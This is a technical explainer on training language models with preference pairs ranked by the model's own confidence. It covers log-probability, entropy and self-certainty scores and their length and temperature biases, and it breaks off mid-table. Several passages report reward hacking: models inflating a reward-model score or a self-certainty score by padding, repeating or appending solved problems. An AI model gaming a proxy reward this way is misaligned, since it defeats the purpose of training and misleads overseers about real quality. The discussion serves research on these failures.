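# Building preference pairs by ranking a model's sampled responses by its own confidence

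## What the method does and the background it needs

Confidence-ranked preference training is a way to train a language model on its own answers without an outside judge. The model answers the same prompt several times. A program ranks the answers by the probability the model assigned to each, then labels a likely answer "chosen" and an unlikely one "rejected". It then trains the model as though a person had preferred the chosen answer.

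Suppose the prompt is a word problem: "A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pens. How many pens does she have left?" The model produces four responses. The probabilities below are illustrative and much larger than those of real responses, because a response's probability shrinks quickly with length.

| Response | Probability | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29. | 0.24 | chosen |
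| She has 29 pens left. | 0.08 | none |
| 12 − 7 = 5, and 3 × 5 = 15. | 0.05 | none |
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 31. | 0.02 | rejected |

One training update then shifts the model's weights slightly, so the worked answer of 29 might rise from 0.24 to 0.264 and the answer of 31 might fall from 0.02 to 0.018.

Here the pair is right because 29 is the correct answer, but the method did not check the arithmetic. A model prone to subtracting before multiplying might have given the answer of 15 a probability of 0.30. The same program would then have made 15 the chosen response and trained the model to repeat its mistake. Whether the method works therefore depends on when a higher probability under the model means a better response.

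### From token probabilities to the probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

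Sampling means picking a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, so one prompt can yield four different responses. A setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, controls how random the pick is. In the same toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, so nearly every sample would begin the same way. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The method needs some randomness because four identical responses cannot be ranked.

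The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and everything written so far:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $|y|$ the number of tokens. $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for a language model in training when viewed as a probability distribution over responses. If the toy model continues with "all" at 0.44 and then "the" at 0.77, the two-word continuation has a probability of about 0.34. A response of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about seven in ten billion, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum, called the sequence log-probability, is about −21 for that response, and it ranks responses in the same order as the product.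 Each further token can only lower the sum, so it favours short responses, and several other confidence scores exist partly to correct for that.

This number applies to an exact string of tokens. In the pens example, the answer 29 has a total probability of at least 0.32, split between two wordings. Both are correct, but the terse wording scores only a third as high as the worked one. The number also doesn't measure truth, because training on ordinary text rewards the model for predicting what people wrote. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

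In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) built a method of this kind that uses ten responses per prompt and no human labels or answer key. It differs from the pens example in two ways. First, it starts one response from each of the ten most likely first tokens and then always takes the most likely next token, instead of sampling at random. Second, it ranks the responses by the model's confidence in the tokens that state the final answer, excluding the reasoning before them.

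### Preference pairs and their usual labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as better. Developers collect these comparisons because people often find it easier to judge between two responses than to write an expert one, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

To learn from the labels one needs an account of how they arise, and the usual account is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

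$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Under this model, judges will often disagree when the gap is small. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

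Nobody observes $r^*$ directly, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to estimate it from human comparisons, and then use that network to label new responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the now-conventional pipeline, which samples several responses per prompt from the policy (commonly five), scores each with a reward model, and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. A large general-purpose model can also do the scoring. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, grading them with gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the best with the worst. In mathematics and programming, a checker can instead compare the final answer with a reference answer or run tests on the code. All of these labels are external, meaning that they come from outside the model being trained. Confidence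 ranking changes only the source of the score, using the model's own confidence instead.

The case for ranking responses by the model's own confidence is mostly about cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited labelling budget, given that generating more responses is cheap compared with getting people to compare them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable reference answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Other tasks have no reference answer at all. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the examples of clinical counselling and creative writing, where a judge can follow written criteria, but those criteria cover only what their author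 thought of.

External labels are also imperfect. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on a reward model's score alone, that score kept rising while the result on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 after 200 steps. In their creative-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The fair comparison for confidence ranking is therefore with other imperfect proxies, though a reward model fitted to human judgements does contain information that did not come from the policy.

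### The loss that turns a pair into an update

Training on preferences usually has a goal with two parts, a reward to raise and a limit on how far the model may move to raise it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, normally from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops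 the policy from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers.

This goal has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. The step behind direct preference optimization, or DPO, is to solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and to put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

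$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the training set. $\Delta(y)$ measures the change in a response's log-probability since training began.

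In the pens example, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so both $\Delta$ terms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. After the update, the chosen response is 1.1 times as likely as before and the rejected one is 0.9 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.683. Each update pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight that shrinks as the $\Delta$ term for $y_w$ rises further above the one for $y_l$.

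Before any training, the model already gave the answer of 29 twelve times the probability of the answer of 31. The loss depends only on how much this ratio changes relative to the reference model, so the existing gap does not lower the loss, and the update widens the gap (a process called sharpening). The formula also has no term for the source or reliability of a label, so a pair ranked by a panel of mathematicians produces the same update as a pair ranked by the model's own probabilities if both contain the same two responses in the same order.

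### Comparison within a group

Raw log-probabilities are useless for comparing answers to different prompts, since a correct two-page proof will have a far lower log-probability than a wrong one-word answer to a quiz question. Confidence ranking avoids this problem by comparing responses only within a group, which is the set of responses to the same prompt.

The best-known use of groups is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor PPO judges a response against the reward the policy could have expected on that prompt, and estimates that expectation with an additional network about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the additional network and uses the group's average. For each question the program samples $G$ responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath training), obtains a reward $r_i$ for each, and computes an advantage:

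$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some later versions, including the one Baldo and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation.

With the sequence log-probability as the reward, the four responses about pens have advantages of about 1.44, 0.21, −0.31 and −1.34, in the order of the table. DPO on the top and bottom rows does not use the middle two responses.

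Replacing an answer checker with confidence changes what happens when all four answers are wrong. A checker gives each answer 0, so every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the group. Log-probabilities almost never tie, so a confidence ranking still produces a best and a worst response, and training gives that pair the same weight as any other.

### The ancestor in classifiers

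The idea comes from work that predates language models, on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes, in settings with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained a classifier on the labelled examples while also pushing it towards confident predictions on the rest; entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, did much the same by treating the classifier's most likely class for an unlabelled image as its true label. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%. A common variant keeps only pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold, but according to *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), even this can fail when the classifier's predictions are unhelpful. Grandvalet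 and Bengio stated that unlabelled data help only under an assumption, which for their method was that the classes are well separated. When they tested it on data that broke this assumption, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster, the method did no harm because checks against held-out labelled examples had set the weight of the confidence term close to zero. A paper by He et al. traces the line from this work to methods that reward a language model for its own confidence, and finds that such rewards help when the model's initial confidence goes with correctness and fail badly when it does not. Training purely on confidence-ranked pairs relies on the same kind of assumption, but has no labelled examples to show when the confidence term should be given less weight.

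## Scores that measure a model's confidence in a response

To rank responses by confidence, a program must first combine each response's token probabilities into one score. Several methods do this, and switching between them can swap the chosen and rejected labels. The common scores use only the probabilities that the model computes for the response, so they don't require asking the model whether its answer is true.

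### Three responses in three orders

Suppose a model gives three responses to one prompt. Response A has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90. Response B has 40 tokens, each at 0.95. Response C has 18 tokens, each at 0.99, followed by two answer tokens, each at 0.50. A and B also end in answer tokens, which have the same probability as the other tokens in their response.

| Response | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean log-probability per token | Mean probability of the answer tokens |
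|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1.05 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| B | 40 | −2.05 | −0.051 | 0.95 |
| C | 20 | −1.57 | −0.078 | 0.50 |
| Order | | A, C, B | B, C, A | B, A, C |

If the program pairs the top response with the bottom one, ranking by the sum makes A chosen and B rejected. Ranking by the mean reverses these labels. Ranking by the answer tokens makes B chosen and C rejected.

### Sums and averages of log-probabilities

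The simplest score is the sequence log-probability:

$$S_{\mathrm{sum}}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of the token log-probabilities as the only reward in one version of EM-RL, its reinforcement learning method. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. This is the exponential of that sum, so it ranks responses in the same order and gives the same pairs.

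The two scores differ when a method uses the size of the score as well as its rank. Li and colleagues started from majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most frequent one. They concluded that it optimizes the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are identical, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$, which is highest when the model always gives the same response. The resulting loss weights each sampled response by its probability, and one variant adds a constant such as 0.1 to every weight. A long response can easily have a probability far below 0.1, and the constant then gives all such responses nearly the same weight, however much their probabilities differ. Ranking avoids this problem because a response with a log-probability of −300 still ranks above one at −310.

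Each extra token lowers the sum, so B loses to the shorter A even though all of B's tokens are more probable. This effect can be strong. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities to simulate a judge under the Bradley–Terry rule. The judge preferred a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one of at least 30 with an average probability of 0.97, although the model itself would almost never write a short sentence. The model almost always writes long sentences, but there are so many more possible long sentences than short ones that each particular long sentence has a tiny probability.

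The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-probability:

$$S_{\mathrm{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With this change, the simulated judge's preference for the short sentence fell from 0.97 to 0.05. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is $\exp(-S_{\mathrm{mean}})$, so ranking by lowest perplexity is the same as ranking by highest $S_{\mathrm{mean}}$.

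The two versions are easy to confuse in the literature. He and colleagues list the main confidence rewards in a table, where the formula for EM-RL's sequence score includes the factor $1/|y|$, although their text describes the score as a total. The original formula from Agarwal and colleagues does not include this factor. In the three-response example, the factor alone reverses the order.

Averaging has its own weakness, because padding can raise the score. If A continues with 20 tokens of stock phrases at 0.99 each, its mean rises from −0.105 to −0.042 and overtakes B's, though its answer hasn't changed and its sum drops from −1.05 to −1.25. Repetition easily produces such tokens, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is usually easy to predict. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, saw a related effect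 when they sampled 64 responses per competition mathematics problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity tended to favour responses that contained no answer, often because the model had repeated itself, stopped early or rambled. If a model trains on such a score for long enough, these biases can push its writing towards fragments or loops.

An average can also hide the model's uncertainty about the few tokens that matter. The model is unsure of the answer in C, but 18 routine tokens raise C's mean above A's. This pattern is typical of written-out reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that in such reasoning the model is fairly certain about most tokens and uncertain about a small fraction.

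Even so, a length-normalised score contains some information about quality. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used a frozen model to compute the difference in $S_{\mathrm{mean}}$ within each of about 64,000 response pairs graded by GPT-4. Pairs with a larger difference tended to have a larger difference in GPT-4's grades, even when the frozen model gave the higher probability to the worse response. So the size of the difference can show that two responses differ in quality without showing which one is better. The size is enough for filtering human-labelled data, but ranking by confidence uses the sign of the difference to choose the preferred response.

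### Uncertainty over the whole vocabulary

The scores so far use one probability per position, that of the token in the response. Others use the model's full distribution over the vocabulary, written $p_t$ for position $t$. The most common is based on entropy:

$$H(p_t) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\, \log \frac{1}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely, so the confidence score is its negative. Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropies of all positions in a second version of EM-RL. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, average them. He and colleagues give the averaged formula for both methods. As with log-probabilities, the negative sum falls with every uncertain token, so it favours short responses, while padding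 a response with tokens the model is confident about can raise the negative average.

At any position, entropy is the average of $-\log p_t(v)$ over the tokens the model might pick, and over many sampled responses, summed entropy and summed negative log-probability have the same average. For a single response they can differ a lot. For example, two responses to the pens problem are identical up to the last number, which is 29 in one and 31 in the other. If the model gives 29 a probability of 0.92 at that point and 31 a probability of 0.08, the log-probability is −0.08 for the first and −2.53 for the second. The entropy is 0.28 for both, because it depends on the distribution and not on the token sampled from it. An entropy score can therefore separate the correct answer from the wrong one only through what the model writes afterwards.

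Agarwal and colleagues expect the two scores to suit different tasks. They recommend sequence log-probability for shorter mathematics problems, because it can be high even when the model keeps a few plausible lines of reasoning open. They recommend token entropy for long chains of reasoning, where a model might lose its way, because low entropy means the model is nearly certain at every step. But uncertainty at a single step often has little to do with the answer. If the model hesitates between "She has" and "Mia has", the entropy score drops just as it would if the model hesitated between 29 and 31. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes the general point that token entropy is a local measure, while correctness depends on the complete response.

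Kang and colleagues proposed a different measure, self-certainty, which is the average divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one:

$$S_{\mathrm{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,V} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(V \cdot p_t(v)\big)$$

$V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $U$ gives each token a probability of $1/V$. Zhao, Kang and colleagues later used the same formula as the reward in Intuitor, a training method described in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). The table by He and colleagues matches this formula.

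Negative entropy also measures distance from a uniform distribution, but with the two distributions in the opposite order from self-certainty: $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(p_t)$. It weights each token by its probability, so the few likely tokens dominate. Because self-certainty weights the whole vocabulary equally, it depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely tokens are.

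Entropy and self-certainty can disagree even with a vocabulary of four words. Probabilities of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 give an entropy of 0.40 and a self-certainty of 1.27. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give an entropy of 0.71 and a self-certainty of 2.42. In the second case, entropy is correctly higher because the model is almost evenly split between two words. But self-certainty is also almost twice as high, because the model gives the other two words almost no probability.

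The argument for self-certainty is mainly empirical. Kang and colleagues plotted several scores against response length, using 64 responses to each question in a mathematics benchmark. Longer responses tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty. They also give an example in which a model makes a mistake in the first step of solving a quadratic equation, then calculates correctly from there. Self-certainty stayed lower in the later steps than in a correct solution, while perplexity hardly differed. If this held generally, an early error would lower self-certainty at many later steps and so have a larger effect on the average over the whole response, but one example can't establish that.

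### Confidence in the answer alone

Instead of averaging over everything, a program can score only the tokens that state the final answer. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer span $a$:

$$S_{\mathrm{gap}}(y) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t \in a} \Big[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\Big]$$

Another confidence score uses the gap between the highest and second-highest token probabilities at each position $t$, $p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$. If the top token has probability 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the gap is 0.85. With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, it is only 0.05. Van Niekerk and colleagues used this score to build their preference pairs.

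Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that the top token's probability alone can mislead, but their example, a token at 0.60 with a rival at 0.55, is impossible because the two probabilities add up to more than 1. When the top token's probability $p$ is at least one half, its lead over the second token is between $2p - 1$ and $p$, so at high confidence this gap is nearly the same as $p$ itself. In the three-response example, B's gap is at least 0.90, A's is between 0.80 and 0.90, and C's is below 0.50, so the order is again B, A, C. Wang and Zhou tried the top probability by itself and found it only slightly worse than the gap.

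One of the paper's examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. In one response, Google's PaLM 2 model immediately answered $60, with a gap of 0.029. Another response worked through the discount and reached the correct $64, with a gap of 0.994. Most of the responses printed in the paper gave $60, so a majority vote among them would have chosen the wrong answer.

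Wang and Zhou then had the same model produce ten responses to each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, starting from ten different first tokens, and compared three ways of picking one. Choosing the response with the highest sequence log-probability gave a correct response 37% of the time, the highest length-normalised log-probability 51%, and the largest answer gap 72%. Generating one response from the most likely token at every step gave 44%, so ranking by sequence log-probability was worse than not ranking. Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that accuracy correlated best with confidence in the last few tokens of a response, and little with confidence in the early tokens.

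The gap depends heavily on the text before the answer. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM 2 whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. The gap was 0.207 for the response "Even", 0.0 for "He was born in an even year", and 0.978 for "Cage was born in 1964, an even year". All three responses are correct, but only the last gives the birth year, which determines the answer, before answering.

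Faulty reasoning can make a model just as confident in its answer. One of the wrong responses to the pens problem subtracts before it multiplies, and so ends in "3 × 5 = 15". Once the model has written "3 × 5 =", almost the only plausible next token is 15. The mistake came earlier, outside the answer span, so the wrong answer's score may be close to the maximum. Answer-span confidence is therefore more useful for detecting guesses than for detecting a wrong method applied consistently.

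The gap can be misleading for randomly sampled responses because it uses the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at a position, regardless of which token the response contains. If the model gives 29 a probability of 0.92 and 31 a probability of 0.08, a response ending in either number has a gap of 0.84. Wang and Zhou, and later van Niekerk and colleagues, avoid this problem by choosing the most likely token at every position after the first. A program that samples at random can instead use the probability of the answer tokens in the response.

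All answer-span scores need an answer that software can find. In arithmetic, it can take the last number in the response, and in multiple choice, the last option. Van Niekerk and colleagues append the words "So the answer is", let the model continue, and look for the answer it gives in the original response. According to *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), the score can change noticeably with the wording of this marker or with which occurrence of the answer the program picks. If a response works out that 36 − 7 = 29 and then repeats that Mia has 29 pens, the probability of the second 29 mostly reflects the model's ability to copy the first.

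Free-form questions have no standard answer span, as *GCoT-Decoding* also notes. The answer in a program, an essay or a reply to someone in distress isn't confined to a couple of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues give this as a reason for using entropy over the whole response in code generation. Many of the tasks for which external labels are hardest to get are free-form, and for free-form tasks the choice is largely between sums and averages, both of which have length biases.

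### Settings that change the score

The same formula can give a response different confidence scores, because the probabilities depend on the settings used to run the model. Temperature affects which responses enter the group, and it also affects their ranking if the program divides the logits by it when scoring. Li and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5, and their pseudocode applies the same temperature when it computes the probabilities.

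Temperature can greatly change the probability of a response. In the earlier example, each of the response's 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9. If a single rival token holds the remaining 0.1 at every step, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises each 0.9 to 0.988, and the probability of the whole response rises from about seven in ten billion to about 0.09.

Temperature can also change the order. Under the same assumption of one rival per token, a temperature of 0.5 changes the sequence log-probabilities of A, B and C to −0.12, −0.11 and −1.39, so the order goes from A, C, B to B, A, C. A lower temperature moves the probabilities of confident tokens closer to 1, so B's length lowers its score very little. It leaves an even split at 0.50, so C's penalty stays the same.

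Truncation has a similar effect. Most samplers discard unlikely tokens before they draw one. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes the two usual rules, which keep either the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (top-p), then rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1. With a common setting of $p = 0.95$ and a temperature of 1, each token in response B is the only one kept at its position. Its probability rises from 0.95 to 1, and B's sequence log-probability becomes 0. Self-certainty can no longer be computed, because its formula takes the logarithm of every token's probability and discarded tokens have a probability of zero. It is safer to sample with whatever settings give useful variety and then score every response from the full distribution at one fixed temperature.

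Confidence scores also depend on the prompt template, which is the fixed text around a question, such as the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The template is part of $x$ in every formula above, so changing it changes every probability. Models that have only learned to continue ordinary text can perform badly with an unfamiliar template. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K questions in a chat format, it produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of them. The same model got about 30% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test that they ran in the test's own format, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Repetitive text can get a high averaged score even when it is nonsense, and low probabilities under an unfamiliar template may reflect the format more than doubt about the answer.

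The last choice is the scorer, the model whose probabilities the program uses. It can be a frozen copy of the policy or the current policy. The two are identical before the first update. Afterwards, the current policy tends to give higher scores to the kinds of response it has just trained on, so its scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. A frozen copy always gives the same response the same score, but the policy can drift towards text that the copy scores too highly.

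Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward and compared a frozen scorer with one that used the current policy. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to answer the question and then append another problem that was already solved. This raised the score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with the current policy as scorer stayed stable. Kang and colleagues had concluded from their length plots that a model could not inflate self-certainty with longer, meaningless reasoning, but those plots covered ordinary responses, not the unusual ones that training for a higher score can produce.

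Methods differ in how long they keep the scorer frozen. Li and colleagues describe their scorer as a frozen copy, but in their pseudocode it is the current model, held constant only during a single update. Van Niekerk and colleagues score all their responses with a frozen model before any preference training begins, so the policy cannot adapt its outputs to the scorer while the pairs are being made.

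## From a group of responses to chosen and rejected pairs

A confidence score puts the responses to one prompt in order, but DPO trains on pairs, so the program still has to decide which responses to pair. The procedure is short:

```
for each prompt x:
    Y = N responses sampled from the policy
    remove duplicates from Y
    if Y has fewer than 2 responses: go to the next prompt
    for each y in Y: s[y] = confidence of the scorer in y
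    sort Y by s, highest first
    for each (chosen, rejected) that the selection rule picks from Y:
        if s[chosen] - s[rejected] >= delta:
            store (x, chosen, rejected)
```

Sampling takes the most compute. With 10,000 prompts and N = 8, the model writes 80,000 responses, and keeping one pair per prompt leaves at most 20,000 of them for training. Van Niekerk and colleagues need this extra sampling only to build the dataset, since the trained model answers with a single response. Scoring takes much less compute, because one pass over a finished response gives all its token probabilities.

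The smallest group has two responses. *West-of-N* (2024) describes labelling such pairs with a preference model as a simple way to make synthetic preference data. *BEACON* (2025) adapts the group size to the prompt, starting with three responses and sampling up to 16. It ranks them with a reward model and drops any prompt whose responses all get the same score.

Removing duplicates saves training time, because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel when a pair's responses are identical, so the pair has no effect. Pairs of near-duplicates are almost as useless. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* assumes that each prompt's candidates include clearly different responses, because otherwise no number of comparisons would show how the policy should change. In arithmetic, a stricter program could keep only the highest-scoring response for each final answer, so that every pair compares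 two different answers.

The threshold `delta` removes pairs whose scores are nearly tied. Without it, a difference of 0.001 in log-probability counts as much as a difference of 10. The threshold must be chosen to suit the score. Responses A and B from the earlier three-response example differ by 1.00 in their sums of log-probabilities but by only 0.05 in their means, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the pair if the score is the sum and drop it if the score is the mean.

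### What a comparison within one prompt leaves out

As with rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. For example, if a prompt about a person with a rare name lowers the log-probability of every response by about 5, the ranking stays the same. Sorting also removes the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change the order.

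Comparing only within a group also discards any sign that the whole group is good or bad. If a problem is too hard for the model, all its responses may have low confidence scores, but the ranking keeps only the differences between them.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a large language model grade responses from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different selections of pairs. They recommend pairs in which both responses score at least 8. A ranking within one group cannot identify such pairs because it gives only the order of the responses. A program could require a minimum confidence score, but this would mean comparing scores across prompts, and raw log-probabilities are poorly suited to that.

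### Groups that are all wrong or all right

A ranking always has a top and a bottom, so it yields a chosen and a rejected response even when all the responses are correct or all are incorrect. *HS-STaR* (2025) instead uses an answer checker to pair correct responses with incorrect ones. The number of pairs from a prompt is the smaller of the two counts, so a prompt yields no pairs if its responses are all correct or all incorrect.

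| Correct responses out of 8 | Pairs from an answer checker | Pair from the top and bottom of a confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | two wrong responses |
| 3 | 3 | one right and one wrong in either order, or two of the same kind |
| 8 | 0 | two right responses |

In the pens problem, a model that tends to subtract first might write "12 − 7 = 5, and 3 × 5 = 15" in most of its eight attempts and "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 31" in one. Both answers are wrong, but the second response uses the right method and gets only the subtraction wrong, so a teacher would probably prefer it. Confidence ranking is likely to choose the first, and training then favours the wrong method. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce errors that the model makes confidently because of gaps in its knowledge.

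When all eight responses are right, the model can only learn about form from the pair. If the chosen response shows the working and the rejected one is "She has 29 pens left", training makes that correct response less likely because of how it is written. That may be harmless, or even useful if written-out working helps on harder problems. But the score determines which form is preferred, and a score that ranks short responses higher could train the model to skip the working.

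A reward model also ranks groups that are all right or all wrong, but its order can reflect human judgements of method or clarity.

How often these groups occur depends on the model's accuracy on the prompt and on the group size. If each response is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ responses are alike with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

For a group of eight, this probability is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. When $p$ is 0.9, it is 82% for a group of two and about 0.1% for a group of 64.

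A larger group is more likely to contain both right and wrong responses, but the pair uses only two of them. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the top and bottom responses would be a random pair. At $p = 0.9$, such a pair has one right and one wrong response only 18% of the time, whatever the group size, and in half of those cases the wrong response is the chosen one. A larger group therefore improves the pairs only to the extent that confidence tracks quality. Pair accuracy counts only pairs whose responses differ in quality, so it doesn't measure how many stored pairs contain two responses of equal quality.

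Temperature affects $p$ itself. In the earlier case, the last number is 29 with probability 0.92 and 31 with probability 0.08. At a temperature of 1, a group of eight has about a 49% chance of containing at least one 31. At 0.5, the probability of 31 drops below 0.01 and the group's chance falls to 6%. At 2, the group's chance rises to 87%, but this temperature also disrupts every other token, so the rejected response may be gibberish instead of a plausible mistake. The responses in such a pair differ in quality, but the pair teaches the model little because the model rarely writes gibberish at normal settings.

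### Which responses to pair

A score that picks out good responses may not make good pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves that two rankings can agree on the top responses and still produce different pairs, because the pairs also use the lower ranks. The tests in which Wang and Zhou picked one response out of ten by its answer gap are therefore evidence about the chosen half of a pair, but they provide little evidence about whether the lowest-ranked response should be the rejected one.

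This table lists several common selection rules. Its last column shows the direction of the first DPO update for a group of four responses, ordered from most to least confident. Each pair adds 1 to its chosen response and subtracts 1 from its rejected one.

| Rule | Pairs from N responses | Net push on ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top against bottom | 1 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
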